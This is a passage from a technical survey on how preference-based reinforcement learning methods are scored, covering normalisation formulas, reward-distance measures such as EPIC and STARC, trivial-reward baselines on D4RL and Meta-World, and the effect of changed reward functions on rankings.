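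The correlation between scores and ratings of whether the agent had done the task ranged from 0.78 on Meta-World to 0.26 on HumanoidBench, with 0.57 on a set of standard locomotion tasks and 0.36 on the care tasks. There were only two raters, and forward speed and contact force are hard to judge from a video, so rater error probably explains some of the mismatch. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because hardly anyone would mistake rocking in place for walking.

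### When people supply the labels

Human labels don't come from the task reward, so raters may prefer behaviour that the reward penalises. In the drone experiment, for example, Merk and colleagues' handwritten reward subtracts as much for drifting one metre out of the loop's plane as for losing 6 metres per second of speed. Someone watching the loop from the side sees the speed clearly, but sees the drift only as a slight change in the drone's apparent size. An agent trained on that person's labels could therefore fly a loop that person is delighted with but lose points at every step for drifting.

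Merk and colleagues give no task-reward score for the agent trained on human labels, so it is unknown whether this happened. They let the rater choose which saved version of the policy to keep, assuming that a real user would have no reward to choose by. That policy then flew the loop on a real 220-gram drone. The rater also taught a vertical figure-eight, for which no reward existed. The method's 88.4 per cent comes only from the simulated labels, so it measures how well the method recovers the handwritten reward. The flights taught by the rater, which best represent the method's purpose, have no score.

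The opposite can happen too. Metcalf and colleagues had a crowd teach an agent to "walk", but it learned to run. Agents trained on human labels for the walking task still reached 0.80 of the reference agent's reward late in training. The Control Suite's walking task rewards an upright body and forward speed, and running provides both. Metcalf and colleagues add that in their example of the "run" it is hard to tell whether both feet ever leave the ground, so the two gaits may even be swapped, which the scores would not show.

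### Three formulas for one name

Papers rarely compare raw returns across tasks. They divide by the result of a reference agent or rescale against it, and they do so in different ways. B-Pref uses a simple ratio:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the preference-based agent}}{\text{average return of an agent trained on the task reward}}$$

Lee and colleagues report it at convergence, when the agents have stopped improving. Metcalf and colleagues compute a ratio at every step of training and average the ratios:

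$$\text{NR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{r_t(\text{preference-based agent})}{r_t(\text{reference agent})}$$

Here $T$ is the number of training steps and $r_t$ is the task reward an agent earns at step $t$. Offline papers mostly use a third formula, which sets a random policy to 0 and a reference policy to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{reference}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

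The following invented numbers show how the two formulas that use only final returns behave. Episodes last 1,000 steps.

| Invented case | Agent | Reference | Random | Ratio | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reference | 600 | 900 | 100 | 0.67 | 62.5 |
| Same agent, weak reference | 600 | 650 | 100 | 0.92 | 90.9 |
| Different learning algorithm | 400 | 600 | 100 | 0.67 | 60 |
| First case, 1 added to every reward | 1,600 | 1,900 | 1,100 | 0.84 | 62.5 |

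The agent in the second row is no better than the one in the first, but the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.92 because the experimenters tuned the reference badly. In the third row, an agent with two thirds of the return gets the same ratio because the reference for its algorithm is weaker by the same proportion. Lee and colleagues normalise to make different learning algorithms comparable, and dividing each algorithm's return by its own reference does distinguish the loss due to preference learning from the strength of the algorithm. But for a reader who wants a robot that walks, the agent with a return of 600 is the better choice.

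In the last row, the reward for every step is 1 higher. When all episodes are equally long, this does not change which behaviour is best. It raises the ratio but leaves the rescaled score unchanged.

When returns are negative, a worse preference-based agent gets a higher ratio. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, trained agents to reach a goal in a maze where every return is negative. The agent that learned from preferences ended at −5.57 and the one trained on the task reward at −5.19. The ratio is 1.07, which wrongly suggests that the preference-based agent did better. When they moved the wall and trained again on the same rewards, the preference-based agent did do better, with −5.04 against −6.59, but its ratio would be 0.76. This second result also shows that the return of an agent trained on the task reward is not an upper limit. Rescaled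 scores can exceed 100 for the same reason, as they do on some D4RL tasks.

A benchmark can publish the two end points of the rescaled score once, so that papers needn't train their own reference policy. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), for example, uses the scaling factors supplied with each environment. Scores on the same task are then comparable between papers, provided they all use the same version of the factors. Comparisons between tasks still depend on how good each reference policy was.

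### Which part of training?

The choice of period can matter as much as the formula. Metcalf and colleagues' oracle-trained standing agents averaged 0.60 up to the last round of labels, 0.96 after it, and 0.82 over the whole of training. The same runs therefore support saying that learning from preferences reduces the reward by 4 per cent or by 18 per cent. The 4 per cent figure describes the agent somebody would end up using, while the 18 per cent figure also reflects how long the agent took to reach that level. Both are reasonable to report, but a 0.82 from one paper and a 0.96 from another may describe equally good agents.

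An average of ratios can also mislead because the reference agent's returns are very low early in training, so a small difference makes a large ratio. In an invented example with three checkpoints, the reference agent has returns of 20, 500 and 900, and the preference-based agent has 40, 250 and 810. The ratios are 2, 0.5 and 0.9, and their average is 1.13, although the preference-based agent finished behind and had a lower total return.

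Other papers report performance at the best point in training. Merk and colleagues take the highest mean evaluation reward. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* smooths each run over its last eight evaluations, averages over eight seeds, and then takes the maximum of that curve. Smoothing first makes a lucky spike less likely to decide the result. But finding the maximum still requires the task reward, so a user with only preferences couldn't identify that point.

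Merk and colleagues' results also show how much a score can depend on the reference. On the drone loop, their method reached 382.4 and the reference 432.4, which gives the 88.4 per cent. On the Control Suite's walking task, it reached 815.1 against 930.7, or 87.6 per cent. The percentages are almost identical, but the walking reference came close to the maximum of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 12 over three runs. On the drone loop, the reference's standard deviation was 190.8, and agents often failed to get beyond an initial half-flip. The same method would have scored 70 per cent if the drone reference had been one standard error higher, and 119 per cent if it had been one standard error lower.

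### Scores without a common unit

Normalising helps only when a paper reports returns. Papers in this field also report success rates, game scores and, for language models, win rates, and a figure of 75 per cent means something different for each measure.

A *success rate* is the share of attempts that meet a fixed criterion. A robot arm that stops a centimetre short of the button counts the same as one that never moved, though their returns may be far apart. A method can therefore double its success rate with only a small gain in return, or greatly increase its return without succeeding more often. A *game score* is in points whose size the game's designers chose, so a point in one game has no equivalent in another. A *win rate* is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one language model's answer to another's. Equal models get 50 per cent, and the same model can fall from 75 to 40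 per cent if it is compared with a stronger rival or scored by a different judge.

Units such as success rate and return can't be converted into one another because they measure different things. Dividing each score by a reference system's result doesn't make them comparable either, since a robot arm at 0.9 of its reference's success rate and a walker at 0.9 of its reference's return haven't necessarily done equally well.

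Averaging over tasks raises the same problem within a single paper. If the scores are raw, the task with the largest numbers dominates the average. In Yuan and colleagues' five Atari results for scripted labels, Q\*bert alone supplies 97 per cent of the total, so an average could hide that a method did worse on the other four games. Normalising the scores prevents this, but the average can still hide which tasks account for a difference. Over the whole of training, Metcalf and colleagues' crowd-trained agents scored an average of 0.11 below the oracle-trained agents across three tasks, but the gap was 0.22 on standing and about 0.05 on each of the other two.

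*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares methods by counting wins. Within each of 21 tasks, every run of one method is compared with every run of another, and the run with the higher score wins. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the wins into one rating per method. The tasks don't need a common scale, because scores are only compared within the same task. However, the ratings don't reflect the size of each win, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

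### Comparing the rewards themselves

All these scores come from a trained agent, so they depend on both the quality of the learned reward and how well the algorithm trained on it, which is partly luck. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good reward can therefore get a bad score if the algorithm fails to optimise it, and a bad reward can get a good one. For example, if a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still heads for A. The error affects the agent's behaviour only when A is no longer reachable and it chooses C.

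One proposal is to measure the distance between the learned reward and the task reward without training an agent. Subtracting one from the other is not enough. Doubling every reward changes the values without changing an agent's decisions, while a very small reward and its exact negative have almost the same values but lead to opposite behaviour.

*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change that is also harmless. It gives every state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent gets extra reward for entering a promising state and loses it on leaving. Over a whole episode these gains and losses cancel, apart from a term for the starting state that the agent can't influence, so the best policy stays the same.

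Gleave and colleagues' measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, ignores all these harmless differences. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a *coverage distribution*, a collection of transitions on which to compare the rewards, for example those from an agent that acts at random. A transition is a state, an action and the next state.
2. Convert both rewards to a standard form that removes any potential shaping:

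$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$, each drawn independently.

3. Compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over the chosen transitions. Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts.
4. Turn it into a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

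The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

A tiny world shows what the second step does. An agent can be in place X or place G and may move or stay. One reward pays 1 for every step that ends in G. The other is the same reward with shaping added, using $\Phi(X)=0$, $\Phi(G)=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$:

| Step | First reward | Second reward | Standard form of either |
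|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to G | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| G to X | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| G to G | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two columns are identical in standard form, so their EPIC distance is 0, even though the second appears to penalize leaving G and give no reward for staying there. The plain correlation between them is only 0.71. *CRED* (2026) scores learned rewards by their plain correlation with the true reward, for ten simulated users with different goals, so its accuracy figures and EPIC distances are another pair of measures that can't be converted into each other.

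Later measures fix weaknesses in EPIC. Because EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, it evaluates the reward model on impossible moves, such as a robot standing upright at one moment and lying ten metres away at the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for these moves because they are so far outside its training data. It proposes DARD, which uses the environment's dynamics to pick the next states.

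In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) describe a family of distances that also ignore how a reward is spread over the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays the same. They prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and that it bounds the worst possible loss from above and below. Using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, they measured how well each distance tracked *regret*, the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

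The proofs cover finite environments, and the estimates were rough on a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. The distance between the task reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0 but was estimated at 0.90, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the task reward's negative. These estimates put the three rewards in the right order, but a single value is not very informative. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where only a few transitions are available for the comparison.

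### Why a close reward can train a bad agent

A small distance is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee a good agent. In their maze, Gleave and colleagues compared the task reward with four learned rewards. One model had learned from the reward values themselves, one from preferences, and two from an expert's demonstrations. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which equals the task reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it pays more than the goal does. The table gives the EPIC distance to the task reward for three coverage distributions, and the return of agents trained on each reward:

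| Reward | Random behaviour | Expert behaviour | Mixture | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

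For the four learned rewards, the distance predicts the return well. Mirage is closer to the task reward than any of them when the transitions come from random or expert behaviour, yet the agent trained on it does about as badly as the worst of the agents trained on those four. Neither a random agent nor an expert is likely to pass the remote spot, so the comparison hardly ever includes it. An agent trained on Mirage learns to go there because the reward is high. The mixture of behaviours covers enough of the maze to expose the problem, but Gleave and colleagues built Mirage and so knew which part the comparison had to include.

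Preference-based learning is prone to this kind of failure. Suppose a reward model rates every pose in the labelled clips correctly except one, which it rates far too highly. If that pose appears only once in 10,000 steps, the model's average error is tiny. The agent then discovers the pose and holds it for the rest of the episode, so it spends most of its time in the one pose the model gets wrong. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an *error-regret mismatch* in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but also that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions for which the agent can still do badly. Keeping the agent close to a known policy, a common precaution with language models, doesn't remove the problem.

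EPIC's own guarantee leaves plenty of room for it. Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by optimising reward $B$ when $A$ is the true one is at most

$$16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward and $K$ measures how much more often the trained agents make some transition than the coverage distribution contains it. $K$ is at least 1, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the distance gets multiplied by 1,600 or more. For a spot like Mirage's, which the sample almost never includes, $K$ is enormous and the limit says next to nothing.

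In related work on language models, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compares two sizes of one reward model, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The two predicted human preferences about equally well but gave different results when used as the reward in training.

A distance and a trained agent's score therefore complement each other, and Gleave and colleagues recommend reporting both. But EPIC, DARD and STARC all need the true reward, just as the score does, so the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for datasets that already contain it. For other tasks, Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders collect a large set of human judgements once, train a proxy reward on them, and measure all learned rewards against the proxy. If the proxy is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of what people want, a reward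 at distance $d$ from the proxy is at most $d+\varepsilon$ from what people want. However, nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ directly, and the proxy would itself be a learned reward, with errors wherever its labels are sparse.

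## Do the test tasks need a learned reward at all?

A high score is evidence for a reward model only if the agent would have done worse without it. The simplest check is to train the same agent on a trivial reward, such as zero at every step. On several popular offline datasets, agents do about as well with a trivial reward as with the task reward, so scores on those datasets are weak evidence about the labels.

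### Zero and constant rewards on D4RL

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) present OPRL, the offline method that collects preferences on pairs where its reward models disagree, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Before testing it, they trained agents on three versions of each of 17 D4RL datasets: one with the task reward, one with every reward replaced by the dataset's average, and one with every reward set to zero. In the main experiment they used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), and they averaged each result over three seeds. They also recorded the return of a random policy.

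From these returns they calculated a degradation percentage:

$$100\% \times \frac{\max\big(R_{\text{task}} - \max(R_{\text{constant}}, R_{\text{zero}}, R_{\text{random}}),\ 0\big)}{R_{\text{task}} - \min(R_{\text{constant}}, R_{\text{zero}}, R_{\text{random}})}$$

The numerator is the lead of the task reward over the best uninformed alternative, and the denominator is its lead over the worst. In Maze2D-umaze, where the agent steers a ball through a small maze, the calculation is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or 87.3 per cent. For HalfCheetah-medium, recordings of a running robot with a mediocre policy, it is (4,096.0 − 3,984.4) / (4,096.0 + 285.8), or 2.5 per cent. The table shows ten of the 17 datasets:

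| Dataset | Reported degradation | Random policy | Zero | Constant | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 87.3% | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 |
| Maze2D-medium | 86.3% | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 20.0% | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 2.5% | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 0.0% | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 |
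| Hopper-medium | 0.0% | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 |
| Hopper-expert | 0.0% | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 |
| Kitchen-complete | 25.0% | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen-mixed | 16.7% | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen-partial | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

On six of the 17 datasets, the constant reward gave a higher return than the task reward. On one of them, Hopper-expert, which contains recordings of a one-legged robot, the return was 617.2 with the constant reward and 571.7 with the task reward.

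For their main tests, Shin and colleagues selected datasets with a degradation above 20 per cent, so that a learned reward could make a difference, and five qualified. The two mazes and a traffic task (57.7 per cent) are clearly above the threshold, but HalfCheetah-random is borderline, since the printed returns give 19.98 per cent. It is also a weak test, because AWR reached a return of only 11 even when trained on the task reward.

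The degradation figures for the kitchen tasks are harder to accept. Kitchen-complete and Kitchen-partial have identical printed scores, yet one has a degradation of 25 per cent and the other of zero. Rounding could explain this, since unrounded scores of one third and one quarter would give exactly 25 per cent. But the 16.7 per cent reported for Kitchen-mixed can't be due to rounding, because the constant reward scored 0.5 and the task reward 0.3, for which the formula gives zero.

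The result also depends on the learning algorithm. Shin and colleagues repeated the experiment with BCQ, BEAR and CQL, and the degradation on Kitchen-complete stayed below 20 per cent with all three. On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, which mixes behaviour from different stages of an agent's training, the degradation was 4.6 per cent with AWR and 79.6 per cent with CQL. Part of that gap comes from a change of formula, since the paper divides by the size of the task-reward return alone for the other algorithms. The original formula still gives about 73 per cent for CQL. The choice of formula matters much more on HalfCheetah-random with BEAR, where the task reward led to a return of 0.8 and the zero reward to −0.5. The paper reports this as a degradation of 160.5 per cent, but the original formula gives less than 1 per cent.

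A low degradation can therefore mean that the algorithm makes poor use of rewards, and not that the dataset is unsuitable for testing them.

### What a score of 176 is worth

For their tests of OPRL, Shin and colleagues rescaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the task reward scores 100. On HalfCheetah-expert, OPRL scored 176.4. The returns from their first experiment show what a constant reward would score on the same scale, with no labels at all:

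| Dataset | Constant reward | Learned reward, random queries | Learned reward, OPRL's disagreement queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 13 | 78.2 | 93.5 |
| Maze2D-medium | −16 | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 97 | 102.2 | 103.0 |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 106 | 104.3 | 176.4 |
| Hopper-medium | 104 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| Hopper-expert | 108 | 69.0 | 93.2 |

The labels clearly matter in the mazes. On the two Hopper datasets, both learned rewards scored lower than the constant reward, so the labels appear to have hurt performance. A score of 93 would still look respectable in a paper that didn't include the constant reward.

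The 176.4 corresponds to a return of about 1,040. BEAR, trained on the same recordings, reached 11,329 with the task reward and 11,269 with the constant reward. OPRL's score is so high because AWR's return with the task reward, which is scored as 100, was low. The score also depends heavily on individual runs. It fell to 127.3 when Shin and colleagues used an average that gives less weight to the best and worst of the three seeds. They drew their main conclusions from the five selected datasets, which don't include this one.

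They also designed tasks that an agent can't solve by copying the recorded behavior. One dataset contains 1,000 random recordings of a cart with a pole attached, each 200 steps long. An agent trained on preferences learned to swing the pole anticlockwise for an average of 190 steps, compared with 72 in the recordings. In a small study on Maze2D-medium, six people answered 100 queries each, and an agent trained on 15 answers chosen from the combined pool reached a return of 122.6. The task reward gave 134.6 and a trivial reward gave at most 34.5, so most of the agent's score came from people's labels.

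### Why a trivial reward can be enough

AWR learns by imitating recorded actions, and it imitates some more strongly than others. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\ \exp\left(\frac{R_{s,a} - V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where the average runs over the recorded states and actions. $R_{s,a}$ is the return that followed action $a$ in the recording, $V(s)$ is the average return from state $s$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The exponential is the weight of the action, so actions that turned out better than average count for more. If every reward is zero, then $R$ and $V$ are zero too, and every action has a weight of 1. AWR then simply copies the data, a method known as *behavioural cloning*. If the recordings come from an expert, the copy may be nearly as good as the expert.

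A constant reward can do better than that if some recordings end early. Suppose the hopping robot was in a similar position twice, and fell after 50 steps the first time but kept going for 500 the second. With a reward of 1 per step, the returns are 50 and 500, and their average is 275. If $\beta$ is 100, the action it took the first time has a weight of $e^{-2.25} \approx 0.1$ and the action it took the second time has a weight of $e^{2.25} \approx 9.5$. The agent therefore learns to stay upright, even though the reward contains no information about hopping.

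The returns fit this explanation. On Hopper-random, the constant reward led to a return of 129.8 and the zero reward to 29.1. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so a constant reward gives each one the same total, and on HalfCheetah-random the two rewards led to almost the same return.

The zero point of a learned reward is a convention. Choi and colleagues keep LiRE's rewards above zero, whereas the usual choice allows anything from −1 to 1. On a task where episodes can end early, an always-positive reward encourages the agent to keep the episode going. Two methods could therefore get different scores on Hopper even if their reward models had learned the same thing from the labels.

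### The survival instinct

Copying doesn't explain every case, because some agents with trivial rewards do better than the recordings they learned from. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents to find out why. They used five offline algorithms on datasets from D4RL and Meta-World, with three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the negative of the task reward. On Hopper, the ATAC algorithm often did better with these rewards than both the recorded behaviour and a copy of it, and sometimes better than with the task reward.

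The explanation starts from a precaution that offline algorithms take. An offline agent can't try out an action that is missing from its data, and an overoptimistic guess about such an action could ruin the policy. Most algorithms are therefore pessimistic and treat whatever lies outside the data as bad. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with a wrong reward $\tilde r$ approximately solves

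$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under the wrong reward. The cost $c$ is 1 for any state-action pair missing from the data and 0 otherwise, so the constraint keeps the agent within the data at every future step. Li and colleagues call this tendency the *survival instinct*.

A small grid with a key and some lava shows how this differs from copying. Recordings ended as soon as the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. An agent that copied the data failed, because an action that is common in the data can still lead to a place where the data run out. A pessimistic agent looked further ahead and went to the key with each of the three wrong rewards.

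The instinct only helps if staying within the data amounts to doing the task well, which Li and colleagues call a *positive data bias*. On D4RL's locomotion tasks, this depends on the recordings:

- In Hopper-medium, the return is almost proportional to how long the robot stays up. ATAC and a second strongly pessimistic algorithm, PSPI, generally did well with wrong rewards on this and two similar datasets.
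- Expert data contain little besides good behaviour. All five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards on the expert datasets for HalfCheetah and Walker2D, a two-legged robot.
- The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2D show many ways to stay upright, some of them poor. Agents with wrong rewards generally did worse there than agents with the task reward.
- On the other HalfCheetah datasets, wrong rewards mostly led to a copy of the data at best.

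Algorithms also differ in how much they depend on correct rewards. With wrong rewards, CQL failed almost completely on Walker2D, while IQL, which many offline preference papers use, did better.

The HalfCheetah result can be reconciled with the 2.5 per cent degradation that Shin and colleagues found on HalfCheetah-medium. Both are consistent with trivial rewards making the policy copy the data. AWR copies the data when the reward is zero, and its return with the task reward was only 5 per cent higher.

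To measure the bias of a dataset, Li and colleagues propose

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\big(\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negative}}),\ 0\big)}$$

where $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the returns with the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the bias is 5. If the worst is 0, the bias is 1. With ATAC, the estimate for the expert datasets of Hopper and Walker2D is infinite, meaning that even the worst of the three wrong rewards was enough for the estimated best return.

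Moving from D4RL to Meta-World doesn't by itself solve the problem. Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts at each of 15 Meta-World tasks, ten with a scripted controller and 100 with noise added to its actions. When trained on wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally succeeded at least as often as an agent that copied the recorded actions. In these data, a successful attempt counts as lasting forever, while a failed one stops after 500 steps, so pessimism steers an agent toward success whatever the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate an algorithm's ability to use rewards from the survival instinct.

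### A dataset on which the reward matters

In the paper that introduced LiRE, Choi and colleagues noted that most offline preference papers had tested their methods on D4RL, and they built new datasets to avoid its weaknesses. For eight Meta-World tasks, they trained online agents on the task reward with three seeds and saved everything the agents did. They stopped training when the agents succeeded in about half of their attempts. Because they checked only every 50,000 steps, the final success rates ranged from 32 to 78 per cent. The datasets therefore contain many failures and some successes.

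A second collection covers three tasks. Each dataset has 600 recordings: 100 of an expert doing the right task (half of them with objects and goals in different positions), 100 of an expert doing another task, 200 of random behaviour, and 200 in which each action was equally likely to be the expert's or random. All the recordings have added noise.

Before comparing any methods, Choi and colleagues trained IQL with the task reward and with zero, random and negative rewards. On the box-closing task, it succeeded in 93.4 per cent of attempts with the task reward, 0.5 per cent with zero rewards, and 0.1 per cent with random or negative ones. The gap was large on all eight tasks, although on two of them about a quarter of attempts succeeded with zero rewards.

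The next table compares this baseline with earlier methods that received 500 labels. IPL, like DPPO, learns a policy from the labels without a separate reward model. The first column is an average over the eight tasks, and all figures are success rates in per cent:

| Method | Eight tasks | Sweep | Drawer Open | Sweep Into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 86.1 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 78.8 |
| LiRE | 74.8 | 77.5 | 99.4 | 49.1 |
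| SeqRank | 50.3 | 83.4 | 99.5 | 25.7 |
| OPRL | 42.5 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 25.9 |
| Preference Transformer | 40.9 | 43.1 | 88.7 | 20.5 |
| Plain reward model | 40.4 | 79.8 | 98.1 | 24.8 |
| IPL | 23.8 | 27.2 | 19.0 | 32.2 |
| DPPO | 15.2 | 10.5 | 35.9 | 23.1 |
| Zero reward | 10.3 | 0.2 | 25.7 | 24.7 |

Five of the seven methods did no better on Sweep Into than an agent with a reward of zero, within the variation between runs. Without the zero-reward scores in the last row, a reader would take their 20 to 26 per cent for a modest success. On Drawer Open, IPL's 19 per cent is below the zero-reward score.

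The Preference Transformer and OPRL were meant to improve on a plain reward model, but their averages here are nearly the same as the plain model's. DPPO had the best D4RL average in its own paper but comes last on these eight tasks. This would be expected if good recordings had supported its D4RL scores, but the tasks differ in other ways too, and Choi and colleagues ran DPPO here as a rival to their own method. DPPO was the best method on one task in the second collection, closing a box, with 41.0 per cent against 25.3 for LiRE.

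Some of LiRE's lead comes from its preference formula. SeqRank's average rises from 50.3 to 61.8 per cent when it uses that formula instead of the standard one. Choi and colleagues also tried human labels on a new dataset for pressing a button from above, with one of them answering 200 queries for each of three methods. All three methods used the standard formula, and LiRE succeeded in 78.3 per cent of attempts, SeqRank in 40.9 and the plain reward model in 38.0.

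Researchers still use D4RL. For instance, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the locomotion datasets for which Kim and colleagues collected human labels. Some D4RL datasets do test a reward model, as the mazes show, but finding out which ones requires running the same learning algorithm with a trivial reward.

### Trivial rewards and exploration online

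A constant reward can also be enough for an online agent, which has no recordings to copy. Shin and colleagues cite *DERAIL*, by Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), as finding that a reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often enough to imitate a trained agent on standard tasks. As with the offline Hopper data, the end of an episode can reveal the goal. If an episode ends when the robot falls, a reward of +1 per step encourages it to stay up. If the episode ends at a goal, −1 per step encourages it to get there quickly.

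Episodes of fixed length, like those in the Control Suite, prevent this problem because a constant in the reward adds the same amount to every policy's return. Online results on the Control Suite are therefore less vulnerable to it than offline results on Hopper.

An agent could also make progress just by exploring. PEBBLE's first phase rewards novelty, and a robot that keeps reaching new places may travel some distance and earn some task reward. Lee and colleagues found that this phase improved PEBBLE's results, but both agents in that comparison later received labels, so it doesn't show how much exploration achieves by itself. A direct test would train an agent on only the novelty reward for the whole run and then measure its return under the task reward.

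Even without exploration, a policy's return can be high before it learns anything. On the traffic task that Shin and colleagues used, a random policy had a return of 117.0, or 73 per cent of what AWR reached with the task reward. A method that reaches 80 per cent of the reference on such a task has learned very little, whereas one that reaches 80 per cent in a maze may have learned nearly everything.

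### Which tasks a paper picks

B-Pref's four tasks, two for walking robots and two for a robot arm, all have dense rewards, and the agent receives exact positions and speeds instead of camera images. Good results on them are weak evidence that a method will work on tasks with sparse rewards or on robots that have to rely on a camera.

Many later papers chose other tasks from the 50 in Meta-World. Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six tasks involving doors, windows and a handle. These include neither of B-Pref's two arm tasks and none of the eight tasks that Choi and colleagues used for LiRE. SENIOR and LiRE therefore can't be compared on the same task, and they also differ in that one method is online and the other offline.

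The choice of tasks can decide which method looks best. Averaged over the eight tasks in the table above, LiRE leads the next method by more than 24 points. If the paper had included only Sweep and Drawer Open, OPRL would come first with 94.1 per cent, followed by SeqRank with 91.5, the plain reward model with 88.9 and LiRE with 88.5. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so a reader would probably conclude that sorting clips into lists brings no benefit. Most of LiRE's advantage comes from tasks on which the other methods hardly ever succeed, such as pressing a button behind a wall, where LiRE reached 79.1 per cent and no other method reached 10.

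### Which version of Meta-World

Even the same task can differ between papers because of the undocumented change to Meta-World's reward functions. McLean and colleagues show that this has already led to a wrong ranking. The case concerns three methods that learn ten tasks at once, directly from rewards. A published table had compared Soft Modularization, trained on the old rewards, with two newer methods, PaCo and MOORE, trained on the new ones. McLean and colleagues ran all three on both versions, with ten seeds each. Success rates are in per cent:

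| Method | Published comparison | All on old rewards | All on new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

Soft Modularization ranks last in the published comparison, but it ranks first when the methods are compared on the same version of the rewards, whether old or new. Its lead over MOORE on the new rewards is small. Most of the apparent progress from the oldest method to the newest came from the change of reward.

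*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) reports baseline results that differ from those in the original Meta-World paper and attributes the difference to the rewritten rewards. It adds that better tuning might have improved the baselines.

In preference experiments, changing the reward function also changes the labels. The developers had made the old functions by adapting a single reward, for picking up and placing an object, to all the other tasks. According to McLean and colleagues, an agent that maximised the old reward would not reach a high success rate on some tasks. A simulated rater that uses such a reward prefers the wrong clips, so a method that learns perfectly from its labels still fails the task. The developers wrote the new functions so that PPO, a standard algorithm, could learn each task within 20 million steps, and it reached a success rate of roughly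 90 per cent on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. The release by McLean and colleagues includes both sets of rewards, so a paper can now state which one its simulated rater used.

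## How much of a reported gap comes from tuning and chance?

The same method can solve a task in one run and fail in the next, even if only the random seed differs. The seed determines the networks' starting weights, the agent's random actions and which clips the rater sees. Experimenters average over several runs to reduce the effect of chance. They also choose settings such as learning rates, both for their own method and for the methods they compare it with. A gap between two published scores reflects chance and these settings, along with any real difference between the methods.

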